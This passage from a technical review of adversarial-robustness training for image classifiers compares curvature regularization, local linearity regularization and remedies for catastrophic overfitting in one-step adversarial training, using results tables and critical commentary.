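where z is a random Gaussian vector and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay the same. For small h, this equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues for a CIFAR-10 image are large, so random directions would mostly waste computation. CURE therefore uses directions of high curvature. Qin and colleagues describe the method as relying on the observation that the loss curves most along its own gradient.

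The step h has to be a finite distance. A ReLU network's scores have a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, so as h shrinks the penalty would miss every kink. A longer step can cross kinks, which lets the penalty measure the change in slope.

CURE, which does not train on adversarial examples, raised an 18-layer network's accuracy under a 20-step attack of size 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%. In a wider network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the two methods comparable, but this overstates CURE's results, which were four to seven points lower. The experiment still supports their main claim that low curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a side effect of adversarial training.

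CURE limits how the gradient changes but not how large it is. The local linearity regularizer of Qin and colleagues penalizes both, using the two terms of their inequality from an earlier section:

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

Here γ(ε, x) is the remainder at x, δ is the change at which a short gradient search finds the largest remainder, and λ and μ are weights.

They show that γ alone may be enough. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores, so a loss that is steep in some direction usually also bends in that direction. If p is the probability of the correct class, then

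|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p),

where e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and no error, the gradient can predict a change of at most 0.47. They do not bound e, so this explains why penalizing γ works but gives no guarantee. Including the gradient term still helped on ImageNet.

Qin and colleagues retrained several methods with softplus on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at 8/255. The strong attack tried every rival class in turn.

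| Training | Clean | Weaker attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| Local linearity | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

The stronger attack lowered accuracy by eight points after adversarial training but by only three after either of the other methods. This suggests that the other two methods produced networks with more informative gradients, although the network trained with CURE was still the least robust of the three.

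Training for local linearity was also faster than adversarial training on ImageNet. With a two-step search, a 152-layer network had 47.0% accuracy at 4/255 after 7 hours of training. Adversarial training with 30 steps took 36 hours on the same hardware and gave 39.7%. At 16/255, both methods gave about 6%, and the network trained for local linearity had lower clean accuracy, 51.2% compared with 64.1%.

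The length of the search matters far more in adversarial training. Qin and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 and measured the remainder γ at 8/255:

| Attack steps in training | Size of γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | About 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | About 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | About 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | About 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

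The remainder fell by a factor of about 100 when the number of search steps rose from two to four, and robustness went from none to nearly the maximum. Two steps were enough when the search maximized the remainder instead of the loss. A network trained this way with the γ penalty alone kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on one-step attacks saves compute because each extra step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. But partway through training, accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high and may even exceed accuracy on clean images. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it happened to the network that Gomes trained on one-step attacks.

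*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to the shape of the loss around each image. A one-step attack evaluates the loss only at the end of its step, so the network can lower the loss there while leaving a peak between the image and that point. In one collapsed network, trained with steps of 8/255, accuracy dropped sharply under a one-step attack of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255.

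Their method, also called SORA, tries to stop the step near the peak. Let g be the gradient at the start, p the vector of its signs and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The loss first rises at a rate of ‖g‖₁, and after the step its rate is p·g′. If the rate changes steadily, the loss peaks at

α* = α/(1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

If the rate has halved after a step of 8/255, the peak is at 16/255. If the rate has the same size but the opposite sign, the peak is at 4/255 and the step went past it.

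The method takes almost no extra computation, because the weight update already requires a backward pass on the altered image. SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant and averages the ratio over earlier batches. It caps α* at twice the permitted radius and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*.

The cosine of the angle between g and g′ also gives an early warning. It is close to 1 when the loss is nearly linear and falls as curvature changes the gradient's direction. In one run, it began to drop about 50 batches before the one-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated.

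The clearest evidence for SORA comes from PathMNIST, a set of medical images. SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0.4% for plain one-step training and 1.9% for each of two improved one-step methods. Removing the curvature-based step size cut accuracy under a ten-step attack from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draws barely changed that accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the formula almost always gave the largest permitted step, so those results are little evidence of whether adapting to curvature helps.

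Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the collapse in weight space. Pan trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks and saved both the current weights and a running average of recent weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the current weights' accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under the ten-step attack throughout.

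Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. On the paths to collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Pan concludes that the drift barely changes the training loss, so minimizing the loss does not correct it. The remedy is to return to the averaged weights whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best.

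Pan added this reset to a one-step method that also penalizes the difference between the scores of clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step training with averaged weights, and used roughly half the computation. The evidence for the reset itself is weaker, because it was triggered in only one of the four runs. In that run, raising the threshold from eight to ten points delayed the reset by one epoch, and final accuracy fell from 50.6% to 7.9%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

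The reset also fails on plain one-step training, where Pan measured the drift. Pan attributes this to the drift having a steady direction there, which eventually pulls the average along. But a steady drift suggests that something in training is pushing the weights that way, which is hard to reconcile with a training loss that exerts almost no force on them. Both could be true if the loss has a slight slope whose effect is too small to matter over one interval but adds up over many.

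The curvature and weight-drift accounts are compatible. If training with a one-step attack never measures the loss between the image and the end of the step, weights that produce a peak there can have almost the same training loss as weights that do not. Pan also saw a warning in the gradients, as the directions of the one-step and ten-step attacks began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

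Teymourian and colleagues argue that the collapse affects all images at once, and they use this to justify one step-size limit for every image. But Pan found that the collapse spreads, starting with images that had small margins, and that 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one. Pan's benchmark does not include SORA, so it does not show which remedy works better.

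A third explanation concerns the norm. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observed that the collapse is more common with ℓ∞ steps than with Euclidean ones. An ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the full amount, even if only a few derivatives are large. They measure how many of the d pixel values matter by

P = (‖∇ℓ‖₁/‖∇ℓ‖₂)²,

which ranges from 1 to d. The cosine of the angle between the ℓ∞ step and the gradient is √(P/d). If only about 30 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values matter, this is 0.1, so the step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. They therefore adapt the norm during training, choosing one closer to Euclidean when the gradient is concentrated in few values.

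In their illustration, training collapsed with ℓ∞ steps of 8/255 but not with Euclidean steps of 32/255. These steps differ in length as well as in norm. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a step of Euclidean length 1.74, about 14 times as long as the other, and the loss can curve more over a longer step. A fairer comparison would use steps of equal Euclidean length.
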